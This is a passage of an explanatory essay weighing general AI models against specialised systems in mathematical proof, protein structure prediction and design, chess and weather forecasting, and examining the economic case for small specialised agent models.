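Lean only checks proofs. A proof in Lean is a computer file in which every step must follow from a definition, a rule or an earlier theorem. A small program called the kernel checks each step and accepts the proof only if all of them are valid. The kernel has no trained weights and gives the same result every time it checks a given proof. A general model can also review a proof, as Cogentic's reviewers do, but may miss an error.

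With Lean, mathematicians have much less to check. OpenAI's ten earlier results filled 249 pages, but a reader who trusts Lean's kernel only needs to confirm that twelve formal statements mean what they should, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out. Leech and colleagues give a similar example from October, a 199-page proof whose formal statement is nine lines long. They found that 42% of the 372 results came with a complete Lean proof.

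Lean verifies only the statement it is given. In December, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by finding a space that has the same overall shape as the standard four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. Lean verified the proof for one such space. The accompanying papers argue that infinitely many exist, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026).

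If checking formal proofs counts as a task, Lean is a good candidate for a lasting exception to strong scaling. Mathematicians value it because it is small and predictable, and a larger model would not improve on that. But it gives little support to strong specialisation, since it is not a trained model and does not find the proofs it checks.

### Dedicated provers in 2026

The systems that write Lean proofs have become more general. In 2024, Google DeepMind had trained a network for this kind of search, but its AlphaProof Nexus, presented in May 2026, uses a general model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to write the steps of a proof. Lean checks each step, and its error messages go into the model's next attempt. The system solved nine of the 353 open Erdős problems it tried. The Decoder reports a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem.

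Translation into Lean changed in the same way. AlphaProof's developers had fine-tuned a model to translate problem statements, whereas GPT-6 Astra translated and verified a whole proof of the Navier–Stokes result.

According to Aarhus University, the strongest systems for research mathematics, both formal and informal, are typically built around general models such as GPT Pro and Gemini Pro. This is a judgment about the field, not a controlled comparison. It supports weak scaling but also fits weak specialisation, because many of these systems surround the model with software made for proving theorems.

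### Why general models won

One possible reason is the breadth of the mathematical literature. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer reports finding a favourite technique of his, and two papers that had used it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The technique comes from ergodic theory, the study of the long-run behaviour of moving systems. The Cohen–Lenstra proof also brought ergodic theory into a problem about counting. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the tools used on the Erdős conjecture already existed, but their use in that area appeared to be new.

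*On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations* argues that one passage in OpenAI's work closely resembles a ten-year-old paper that the company did not cite, and concludes that the model must have trained on that paper.

Far more mathematics is written in ordinary language than in Lean, so broader training data could explain why general models overtook provers trained mainly on formal proofs. But in all these examples, the useful knowledge came from mathematics. A model trained only on the whole mathematical literature might have done as well. The transfer experiments are better evidence that other subjects help, though the gains were smallest on the hardest mathematics tests.

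A second possible reason is that mathematical results can be easy to check. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, and OpenAI's chief research officer agreed in March 2026 that AI helps especially where verification is strong, according to a summary on OpenAI's forum. This may explain why AI has advanced faster in mathematics than in medicine. It cannot by itself explain why general models overtook specialists, because AlphaProof had Lean from the beginning. OpenAI's agents also didn't need a Lean proof to find their answer to the Navier–Stokes problem, which was translated into Lean afterwards. The change was that general models learned to write Lean well, so they could use its feedback as specialists did.

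The third possible reason is money. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI executives, running the agents on Navier–Stokes cost "millions of dollars". Most results cost far less. The average result in the October release took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly value at $100 to $1,000. AlphaProof had spent up to three days on a single school-level problem, so general models did not win simply by using more computation on each problem.

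Training budgets are harder to rule out as an explanation. The general models had broader training data and, almost certainly, much more computing power, and the evidence cannot separate the effects of the two. Separating them would require training a model only on mathematics with as much computing power as GPT-6 or Gemini 4. Even if that model did better, few customers would need it. Developers of general models can recover their training costs from programmers, doctors and office workers, so they can spend more on improving a model's mathematical ability than they could recover from mathematical uses alone.

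## Protein prediction and design

Specialised systems might keep their lead longer in protein prediction and design than in mathematics. Most mathematical knowledge exists as text, which language models can learn from directly, whereas much of what biologists know about proteins is stored in databases of molecular sequences and atomic coordinates.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Researchers who predict structures try to work out this shape from the order of the amino acids, called the sequence. Protein designers start with a job, such as attaching to a molecule that causes inflammation, and look for a shape and a sequence that can do it.

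### AlphaFold

Measuring a protein's shape in the laboratory can take years. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts the shape from the sequence in four steps:

1. AlphaFold searches databases for similar proteins in other species and lines up their sequences. If two positions tend to change together from species to species, the amino acids there are probably close together in the folded protein.
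2. A neural network combines these sequences with a table that has an entry for every pair of amino acids, describing how the two lie relative to each other. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C, so part of the network compares entries three at a time.
3. A second network converts the table into atomic positions. It treats the backbone of each amino acid as a rigid piece that it can move and rotate.
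4. AlphaFold passes the result through both networks several more times and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

The inputs, architecture and weights are all specific to proteins. The network is also small, with about 93 million parameters. GPT-3 has roughly 1,900 times as many.

CASP is a contest to predict newly measured protein shapes before anyone publishes them. In the 2020 round, AlphaFold's median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best system's was 2.8 ångströms.

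AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. On a standard test, it placed about 76% of small molecules correctly, compared with about 52% for a widely used program that was given the protein's real structure. Its developers dropped the rigid pieces and used diffusion, a method also used in many image generators. The model starts from random atomic positions and gradually removes the noise. AlphaFold therefore lost some of its built-in knowledge of proteins as it became broader, much as Sutton's lesson would suggest, but it is still trained only on molecules.

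Specialised systems still lead at predicting complete protein structures. OpenAI acknowledged in November 2026 that its GPT-6 models remained behind them, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report.

### GPT-4b micro

Some proteins have no single stable shape, which limits how much a structure predictor can help in redesigning them. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research* (2025) describes GPT-4b micro, a protein design model that also works on these proteins. OpenAI started from a scaled-down version of GPT-4o and trained it further, mostly on protein sequences, with some biological text and tokenized 3D structures. Many training examples also included a description of the protein, related sequences from other species, or proteins it interacts with. Users could then include the same kinds of information in a prompt to request a protein with particular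 properties.

Retro Biosciences, a company that works on ageing, used the model to redesign two of the four Yamanaka factors, proteins that together turn ordinary cells into stem cells. The natural versions typically convert fewer than 0.1% of cells, and the process can take three weeks.

One of the two proteins, SOX2, has 317 amino acids. More than 30% of the model's proposed versions switched on stem cell markers better than the natural protein did, even though they differed from it by more than 100 amino acids on average. OpenAI says fewer than 10% of candidates typically succeed in traditional screens. For the other protein, KLF4, nearly half of the proposals did better than the best combinations from the SOX2 experiment. Experts who had earlier changed single amino acids in KLF4 found one improvement in 19 attempts.

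Combining the best versions of both proteins raised the markers more than 50-fold. This does not mean that 50 times as many cells became usable stem cells. A ratio measured early can be very large, because the natural proteins had produced no detectable amount of two late markers after ten days. But the improvement also appeared in cells from several donors, in a second cell type and with a different way of delivering the proteins. OpenAI discloses that its chief executive, Sam Altman, is an investor in Retro.

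GPT-4b micro is an adapted general model, so its success is compatible with weak scaling. But OpenAI compared it with older laboratory methods and not with another protein model, so the experiment can't show how much the model gained from GPT-4o's general knowledge. A network trained from random weights on the same protein data might have done as well.

### GPT-Rosalind

In April 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for research across the life sciences. Its uses include reviewing literature, analysing data and searching scientific databases, so it is much broader than GPT-4b micro. On BixBench, a test of biological data analysis, it scored 0.751, against 0.732 for the general model GPT-5.4.

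That margin is 1.9 percentage points, or about six questions on a benchmark of roughly 300. With so few questions, each score has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so chance could account for the difference. The choice of general model made a much larger difference, since Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 0.550. On the other hand, GPT-5 scored 0.728, so the gain from GPT-5.4 to GPT-Rosalind was larger than the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

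OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* compares a later version with GPT-5.5 on three tests that OpenAI designed:

| Subject | GPT-Rosalind | GPT-5.5 | Tokens saved by GPT-Rosalind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicinal chemistry | 27.5% | 25.1% | 7.2% |
| Genomics and quantitative biology | 21.6% | 20.4% | 31% |
| Laboratory protocols | 63.2% | 55.8% | 5.3% |

The gain on laboratory protocols is substantial, and because the test uses private data, the answers were probably not in either model's training data. In genomics, the specialised model was barely more accurate but used much less text to reach its answers, which could still justify using it.

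OpenAI also built add-ons that look up biological evidence and run standard analyses, and made them available to users of its general models. A laboratory can therefore use much of the specialised tooling with a general model.

### GPT-6 in the laboratory

GPT-4b micro's developers had trained it extensively on proteins. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code.

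In the main experiment, GPT-6.2 designed binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target. It received the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins. For one of them, IL-7Rα, the model first proposed how a binder might fit the target. It then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support that fit.

GPT-6.2 did only part of the work. Researchers already had a procedure for designing binders, which they had used with RFdiffusion, a specialised model from 2023. GPT-6.2 took over one step of it:

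| Step | RFdiffusion's binders (2023) | OpenAI's binders (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Design the shape | RFdiffusion | GPT-6.2 |
| Choose a sequence that should fold into that shape | Specialised model | Specialised model |
| Select the candidates to test | AlphaFold 2 | Specialised structure prediction tools |

Onava, a protein company, made and tested 322 of the resulting designs, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. RFdiffusion's developers had reported a 19% success rate across five targets, which also included IL-7Rα.

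According to 凤凰网, OpenAI accepts that its rate is lower but points out that such rates depend heavily on how strictly researchers filter the candidates and how they define binding. The rate also depends on the choice of targets. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists 18 successes for IL-17A, 8 for VEGF-A, 5 for PD-L1, 3 for IL-7Rα and 1 for TrkA. If OpenAI tested about the same number of designs for each target, the success rate ranged from 28% for IL-17A to less than 2% for TrkA. A different set of targets could easily have doubled or halved the average.

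AlphaProteo, a specialised design system that Google DeepMind announced in 2024, is a closer comparison because its targets included all five of OpenAI's. Its success rate ranged from 9% to 88% on seven targets, and it failed on an eighth. OpenAI's average is near the bottom of that range. To measure the difference properly, one laboratory would have to test designs from GPT-6.2 and from a specialised model on the same targets, with the same sequence model and the same filter.

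In a second experiment, GPT-6.2 chose sequences instead of shapes. It rewrote the parts of six nanobodies (small relatives of antibodies) that attach to the target, and 70% of the 182 new versions bound. When it redesigned fragments of five antibodies that doctors use as treatments, 66% of 272 versions still bound. These rates are much higher partly because the model started from proteins that already worked. Binding is only the first requirement for a drug, and later experiments would have to test whether these proteins are stable, safe and effective.

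OpenAI also compared its models with specialised ones on computer tests, where the general models did better:

| Task | OpenAI's model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Build a protein around a fixed fragment | 43.7% | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Produce a requested overall shape | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Place a small molecule in a protein | 93% | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

The first result came from an unreleased model. GPT-6.2, the model used in the laboratory experiments, scored slightly below RFdiffusion at designing shapes. oaoage mentions that some scores may reflect memory of published structures. That would matter most for placing small molecules, since many of the correct answers are in public databases.

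RFdiffusion was three years old by then, and specialised models have continued to develop. *RFD4-Proteina*, from NVIDIA and the Institute for Protein Design, which built RFdiffusion, describes a newer model that works with sugars, DNA, RNA and modified amino acids as well as ordinary proteins. The model can also use more computation on harder designs, a technique that has helped general models with mathematics. A general model that beats RFdiffusion may therefore not beat the best specialised model.

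General models do have one clear advantage in design, since researchers can describe what they want in ordinary language. They can ask for a certain number of helices, for example, or for a particular amino acid to be buried where two proteins meet. OpenAI says its models follow such instructions almost perfectly.

### Scientific training inside a general model

OpenAI's experiments leave open how much specialised training a general model needs in biology. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) offers some evidence. It describes a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters, trained on general text and images and on more than 100 specialised scientific tasks. The paper compares this model on 21 tasks with Biology-Instruction, a much smaller language model for biology that was trained on the same underlying biological data.

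The general model averaged 52.45 across all 21 tasks, compared with 39.24 for the specialist. It scored 72.70 on predicting what an enzyme does from its sequence, where the specialist scored 19.79. The specialist scored higher on four tasks, including one on sorting RNA into families, where it scored 63.09 against the general model's 34.50.

Two tasks account for almost half of the general model's lead. One is the enzyme task, and the other is predicting how brightly a protein glows. On the second, the specialist scored 2.57 and the general model 78.14, which suggests that the specialist had hardly learned the task. Without these two tasks, the average lead falls from 13.2 points to 7.8.

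The models differed in more than breadth. Intern-S1-Pro was far larger, and its developers had rewritten the biological data in more fluent language for it without changing the facts. They attribute the improvement to the model's size and its stronger general reasoning, but the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. A trillion-parameter model trained only on biology might have done even better.

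However, size and general ability were not enough without the biological data. Kimi-K2.5, a general model that also has about a trillion parameters, scored 10.7 on this set of tasks. GPT-5.2 scored 10.2 and Gemini 3 Pro 12.0. Unfamiliar answer formats may explain some of the gap, but these models had probably also seen few examples of such tasks. Dalla Riva's rule about complexity would predict these low scores, since being able to read an enzyme's sequence is useless for most of what a general model does.

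Intern-S1-Pro's developers also tried to prevent negative transfer by putting one set of instructions before scientific training examples and a different set before general ones, so that the model could learn to treat them separately. Goldfeder and colleagues might call this recovering specialisation internally.

*Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classed the same model, Intern-S1-Pro, as a specialist. The study tested 28 models on 1,116 questions from chemistry, biology and materials science. The four it classed as specialised in science, all from the Intern family, averaged 25.0%, while the 24 general models averaged 37.3%. The best specialist scored 29.0% and the best general model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9%.

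These questions test a different skill from predicting an enzyme's function. Models had to draw conclusions from laboratory evidence such as microscope pictures, spectra and gels, without claiming more than the evidence supported. They most often erred by reading images imprecisely, which accounted for about a third of a typical model's errors. Better general vision helps with this much more than scientific training does.

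Han and colleagues caution that their comparison does not separate the effects of specialisation from those of size or training methods. It includes only four specialist models, all from one family, so its results may reflect those models more than scientific training in general. As in medicine, a better test would add the specialised training to a single general model. The results so far suggest that scientific training would help much more with enzymes than with laboratory images.

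### Replacement and tool use

General models have begun to replace specialised ones in protein design, but they also use specialised models as tools. In OpenAI's binder experiment, GPT-6.2 replaced a specialised model at the first step and depended on others for the next two. It might have been able to choose the sequences itself in the second step, since it did this successfully for the nanobodies. The third step, selecting candidates, is harder to take over because it relies on structure prediction, where general models are weakest.

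For now, structure prediction is an exception to both forms of the scaling prediction, because the best systems have separately trained weights. That may change, because developers can convert protein structures into tokens and train a language model on them, as they did with GPT-4b micro. A large general model trained on far more of this data might match AlphaFold.

A developer would gain little from training a general model to predict protein structures as long as the model can run AlphaFold whenever it needs one. Selecting binders can also mean checking thousands of candidates, and a network with 93 million parameters needs far less computation for this than a large language model would. Developers would have more reason to do this training if learning about structures also made the general model better at designing proteins or explaining why a design had failed. They might then train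 general models to predict structures while still using AlphaFold for the predictions themselves.

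## Chess engines and weather forecasting

Narrow systems still lead in tasks other than protein structure prediction. Chess engines overtook the best human players about 25 years ago, and general models remain well behind the engines. Weather centres also use systems that only make forecasts, although the newest ones learn from past weather instead of solving physics equations.

### How Stockfish chooses a move

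Stockfish is a free chess engine that regularly wins championships for engines. It combines a search program, which people wrote, with a small neural network trained only on chess positions. To choose a move for White, it works roughly as follows:

1. The search program tries White's legal moves, Black's replies, White's answers to those replies, and so on.
2. At the end of each line of play, the network gives the position a value, such as +0.5 if White is ahead by the equivalent of half a pawn.
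3. The program works backwards from these values, assuming that White always picks the highest and Black the lowest. This gives a value for each of White's possible moves.

If every position had 30 legal moves, looking three moves ahead for each side would mean evaluating 729 million positions. Stockfish avoids most of this work with alpha-beta search, which skips lines that can't affect the choice. Suppose move A guarantees White +0.5. If the program finds a Black reply to move B that leaves White at −1, it can drop B without examining Black's other replies, because A is already better.

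The network has to be fast. Each move leaves most pieces where they are, so the program updates the network's previous calculation instead of repeating all of it. On the fastest hardware, Stockfish 18 can search more than 500 million positions a second.

Until 2020, Stockfish evaluated positions using only hand-written rules. Its switch to a neural network fits Sutton's lesson, since learning replaced human knowledge, but the engine stayed as narrow as before. The Stockfish team reports that version 19 is up to 44 rating points stronger than version 18. They trained its network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a network from another chess engine, Leela Chess Zero.

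### How strong general models are at chess

Chess players have Elo ratings. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, that player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%.

Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026) rated 39 general models in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, using 8,838 chess games from Kaggle Game Arena, a platform where models play each other. The organisers of the platform's first chess contest, held in 2025, said on the news site Chessdom that the models received only text and had no tools.

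The Game Arena ratings only compare general models with each other. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) compares them with engines by having each model play 32 games against eight engines of known strength. Some of these were versions of Stockfish limited to searching a fixed number of positions per move. The public leaderboard chessbenchllm also compares models with engines and includes newer models, some of which have played very few games. Both use the rating scale of Lichess, an online chess site, but chessbenchllm uses the Lichess ratings for slower games.

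| System | Plomecka and colleagues (weakest model = 0) | Bhaskar and colleagues | chessbenchllm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1648 | – | 2243 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1437 | – | 1996 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1315 | 2201 | 2178 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1315 | – | 1867 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1134 | 2071 | 1587 |
| Stockfish, 1,000 positions per move | – | 2597 | – |
| Stockfish, 3,000 positions per move | – | 2838 | – |

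Gemini 4 Carbon is the strongest general model on both lists that include it. Its chessbenchllm rating of 2243 comes from only 13 games, with a 95% confidence interval from 2038 to 2449. Game Arena rates it 333 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Bhaskar and colleagues measured at 2201, so a second estimate of its rating is about 2530.

By these estimates, Stockfish is 300 to 600 points stronger than Gemini even when Stockfish searches only 3,000 positions per move, so Gemini would score between 3% and 15% against it. The fastest hardware would complete that search in six millionths of a second. Stockfish normally searches far more positions, so the full gap must be much larger. Chessdom's *Kaggle AI Chess Exhibition Tournament LIVE* mentions a rating above 3700 for Stockfish, but ratings from different lists are not directly comparable.

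General models have improved quickly. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), OpenAI's o3 was the only rated model that was better than the average chess.com player. A rating of 2243 is far above the average player's but below the 2730 that Bhaskar and colleagues give for a typical grandmaster.

The ratings also depend on how each test works. GPT-5.6 Sol's two Lichess ratings differ by almost 500 points. On chessbenchllm, GPT-5.5 at high effort scores 378, below a program that plays random legal moves, while Game Arena ranks it above GPT-5.6 Sol. Illegal moves may explain part of this. On chessbenchllm, 97.2% of GPT-5.5's first attempts at a move were legal, so it has about a one in three chance of finishing a 40-move game without an illegal attempt.

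Chess skill does not closely follow general ability either. On Game Arena, Claude Opus 5 is rated much higher than GPT-5.6 Sol at draughts but much lower at chess. On chessbenchllm, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a 2023 model that does no reasoning before it moves, scores 1643 and beats many 2026 models. It may have trained on an unusually large number of recorded games. Six of the top seven chess models on Game Arena come from Google, which could also reflect differences in training data.

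A general architecture is enough for strong chess if the training data are narrow. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) describes a network with the architecture of Llama, a family of language models. Training on chess specialised the network's weights for the game, and it reached an estimated rating of 2630.

### General models that use or write an engine

A general model that can run Stockfish can play as well as Stockfish by copying its moves, so its results would measure tool use rather than its own chess ability.

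Bhaskar and colleagues joined the two kinds of system more closely in Queen. It connects a chess network from Leela to a small general language model, so that the language model can read the network's internal representation of the board. They first trained the connection on questions about where pieces are and what they can do, then improved Queen's play in seven rounds. In each round, Queen explained the positions that would follow its most promising moves, and another language model combined these explanations into one for the original position. They trained Queen on the combined explanation if it led to better moves.

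Queen's rating rose from 1782 to 2697, well above the three general models in the same test. But its chess component, the Leela network, rates 2987 on its own, according to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026). By the Elo formula, Queen would score only about 16% against Leela. An early version of Queen that received a written list of the pieces instead of using Leela lost all 32 of its games.

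The general models were better at explaining chess. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, gave itself 3.61 out of 5 for using chess concepts correctly and gave Queen 2.76. A model's scores for its own answers are weak evidence, but Bhaskar and colleagues also acknowledge that Queen sometimes describes patterns that aren't on the board.

A general model could also write its own engine, and in chess it could start from Stockfish's public code. But matching the best specialised programs can be hard. McPheeters (2026), in *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, gave general models one hour to write a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, won 7% of its games against three of the strongest programs written by people. More time would probably help, but even a winning program would be a specialised system built by a general model.

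### How a learned model forecasts the weather

A physics-based forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. A computer divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture to calculate how each part will change over the next few minutes. It then repeats the calculation until it reaches the day being forecast. A learned model starts from the same kind of estimate but uses a neural network instead of the equations.

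The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a physics-based system, IFS, and a machine-learning one, AIFS. AIFS predicts temperature, wind, humidity and other quantities at 13 levels of the atmosphere, along with surface conditions, rain and cloud cover (*MAUSAM*, 2025). On a grid of about 540,000 points, this comes to roughly 48 million numbers. AIFS predicts them six hours ahead, then uses that prediction to calculate the next six hours, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps.

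ECMWF trained AIFS first on data for 1979 to 2018 from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and then on its own operational estimates of the atmosphere. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, works in a similar way. It has only about 37 million parameters and produces a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on one specialised chip.

Small errors in the starting state grow over time, so weather centres also run ensembles, which are sets of forecasts with slightly different starting states or random variations. GenCast, a 2024 model from Google DeepMind, produces ensembles by diffusion, the method that AlphaFold 3 uses for atomic positions. ECMWF's learned ensemble, AIFS-ENS, trains on a version of this score, for which lower is better:

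score = (average distance of the forecasts from the outcome) − ½ × (average distance of the forecasts from each other)

Suppose the temperature is 12°C. An ensemble of two forecasts, 10°C and 14°C, has an average distance of 2 from the outcome. The average distance between the forecasts is also 2, counting each forecast's zero distance from itself. Half of that is subtracted, so the score is 2 − 1 = 1. An ensemble that predicted 10°C twice would score 2. The formula therefore rewards a model for showing how uncertain its forecast is, as well as for being close.

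### Learned forecasts against physics-based ones

In Google DeepMind's tests, GraphCast was more accurate than ECMWF's main physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures, and GenCast beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97% of 1,320. Results from 2025 and 2026 show learned models ahead in routine forecasting too. According to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), AIFS is about a day ahead of the physics-based IFS in forecasting surface sunlight and wind at a height of 100 metres, so its five-day forecasts of these are about as good as IFS's four-day forecasts.

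The researchers checked the sunlight forecasts against satellite observations. They checked the wind forecasts against ECMWF's own estimates of the atmosphere, which come partly from the physics-based system, so the sunlight check is more independent.

*Beyond Resolution* (2025) describes AIFS, ECMWF's learned forecasting model, as equal to or better than physics-based models for many quantities, and about 1,000 times more energy-efficient. But its ensemble version, AIFS-ENS, can't represent small storms as precisely as the physics-based IFS, because its grid points are roughly 28 kilometres apart instead of about 9. AIFS-ENS also takes its starting conditions from the physics-based system, according to *Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts* (2026), so ECMWF still needs physics-based modelling to produce its learned forecasts.

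These results support Sutton's lesson but say little about general models, since IFS and AIFS are both specialists.

Microsoft's Aurora is a foundation model for Earth science, much broader than GraphCast but far narrower than Gemini 4. Its developers trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model on more than a million hours of weather and climate data, then fine-tuned it separately to forecast detailed weather, air pollution, ocean waves and the paths of tropical cyclones. In 2025 they reported that it outperformed existing operational systems at all four tasks. Its success suggests that what a model learns from one task can help with related ones, especially those with little data.

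AIFS is becoming broader in the same way. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) extends the model to waves, sea ice and the ocean surface. The extended model's wave height forecasts have about 10% less error than those of ECMWF's operational wave system, when checked against satellite and buoy measurements.

Earth science, however, is very different from law or computer code. A general language model could in principle write out a forecast number by number, but a ten-day forecast at AIFS's resolution contains about 1.9 billion numbers. Gemini 4 Carbon's chess moves cost about $10 per million tokens. At that price, the forecast would cost about $19,000 even if each number took only one token. Developers would need to compress weather data into far fewer tokens and train a general model on them, much as OpenAI did with protein structures for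 GPT-4b micro.

### Conditions that favour narrow systems

Chess and weather forecasting appear to share four conditions that could explain why specialised systems do well in them. In mathematics, by contrast, general models have overtaken specialised ones.

| Condition | Chess | Weather | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs have a fixed format | Yes, pieces on 64 squares | Yes, the same quantities on the same grid | No, problems vary widely |
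| The task has plentiful data of its own | Yes, engines can play themselves | Partly, one recorded history plus simulations | Partly, systems can generate problems and proofs |
| Results have a precise score | Yes, win, draw or loss | Yes, distance from what happened | Yes, when Lean can check the proof |
| Text adds little | Yes, for choosing moves | Yes, for calculating the next state | No, most mathematical knowledge is text |

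A precise score is not enough, since mathematics has one too. Unlimited data seem unnecessary, since forty years of weather at six-hour intervals is only about 58,000 snapshots, while Stockfish's network trained on hundreds of billions of positions. Each snapshot contains millions of numbers, but they carry much less information than that suggests because neighbouring points usually have similar weather. Physics helps make up for the shortage of data, through simulations and by helping to reconstruct past weather.

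The fixed format and the small value of text are therefore the more likely explanations. Developers can convert fixed-format data into tokens for a general model, so the format mainly makes a specialist cheaper to build and run. The value of text matters more for accuracy. AlphaZero, which Leela is based on, became stronger than the best engines of 2017 by playing itself, without studying human games or books. If knowledge of other subjects doesn't help with a task, the term for mutual benefit in Aghajanyan and colleagues' formula is zero, and a general model can at best approach the accuracy of an equally large specialist.

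Protein structure prediction fits this explanation, since its inputs are sequences and text adds little. But three or four tasks are too few to show which condition matters most. The value of text can also change with the task, since a system that gains little from text when choosing a chess move gains a lot from it when explaining the move.

### What cheaper computing would change

In chess, Stockfish is stronger, faster and cheaper than general models. Gemini 4 Carbon used about 16,000 tokens per move on Game Arena, which cost 16 cents. If computing became a thousand times cheaper, a move would cost 0.016 cents, and few players would care about the expense.

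The difference in strength would probably last much longer. With cheaper computing, a general model could think for longer at the same price, but that doesn't always help. On chessbenchllm, GPT-5.6 Sol rises from 1225 at low effort to 1507 at medium and 1587 at high, then falls to 1495 at the highest setting. The final drop is within the margin of error, but the gains clearly shrink. Stockfish could also search more positions at the same price. Its lead would disappear only if general models learned to play so well that further search no longer helped. Such a limit is known in draughts, where computer scientists proved in 2007 that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

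In weather forecasting, cheaper computing would reduce AIFS's advantage over the physics-based IFS, which could then use a finer grid. It might also remove most of a specialist's advantage over a general model trained on the same weather data. Neither change would be certain, since forecasters could spend the savings on larger ensembles and more frequent forecasts, making the cost of each forecast matter again. Speed would still matter because forecasts have to arrive before the weather they predict.

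### When a general model calls a specialist

Advocates of general models can reply that a general model doesn't need to match Stockfish or AIFS because it can call either one, just as it can use Lean to check a proof. But this reply concedes that strong scaling fails for these tasks, since the best system for choosing a move or calculating tomorrow's weather is not a general model. It doesn't defend weak scaling either. Stockfish would choose the same move if a person entered the position, so it is not built on the general model that calls it.

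The reply is more convincing for the larger tasks that people usually want done. For example, a farmer deciding whether to harvest on Thursday needs a forecast, but also has to consider how ripe the crop is and the cost of hiring a machine. A general model that can call AIFS could be the best system for this decision. That would support weak scaling, and also weak specialisation if the farmer's system has different tools and instructions from one that teaches chess.

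Whether the reply also leaves room for strong specialisation depends on how one measures work. If a student asks a general model why they lost a chess game, the model might have Stockfish examine 20 positions for one second each. The general model does all the work as measured by requests handled or text written, but on the fastest hardware Stockfish would search about ten billion positions to support the answer.

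## Small specialised models and what they cost

Stockfish is far better at chess than any general model, but a small specialised language model can be worth using without outperforming general models. If it reads invoices as accurately as a large general model at a fiftieth of the price, a firm with enough invoices will choose it. This economic case for specialists concerns how widely systems are used rather than how well they perform.

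### The argument from agents

An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, often by calling other programs. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), researchers at the chip maker NVIDIA argue that small models should do most of this work. They call a model small if it can run on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to serve one user. In 2025 that included most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

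Most of an agent's requests are narrow and repetitive, such as turning a sentence into a command, so most of a large model's knowledge goes unused. A developer can fine-tune a small model for one kind of request in a few hours on a GPU, and can also train it to answer in the one format the surrounding software accepts. According to the NVIDIA researchers, a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with 70 to 175 billion.

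Under one proposal, a developer starts with a large model and records its requests and answers. The developer then removes private information, groups similar requests, and fine-tunes a small model on 10,000 to 100,000 examples from each group. The large model still handles open-ended conversations and difficult steps.

One objection to small models is that larger models of the same generation do better on language tasks, as scaling laws predict. The researchers reply that those laws compare models with the same architecture and leave out fine-tuning. Agents also break hard problems into simple steps, where deep understanding may add little. Another objection is that a company serving one general model can pool requests from thousands of customers and keep its machines busy, while the owner of a specialised model may have idle machines and has to pay staff to look after them. The researchers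 accept that this question is still open.

Some of their evidence concerns small general models rather than specialised ones. They cite Microsoft's Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters and matched models with 30 billion at common-sense reasoning and code while running about 15 times faster. If small general models are good enough, a firm can save money without building a specialised one.

### What the success stories compare

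In *Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling*, Jhandi, Kazi and colleagues (2025) at Amazon Web Services fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model to use tools. It passed 77.55% of their test, while an early ChatGPT passed 26.00% and an early Claude 2.73%. But its 187,542 training examples came from ToolBench, which also supplied the test. ChatGPT marked the answers, and nobody had to run the tools, so a model could pass with an answer that only looked right.

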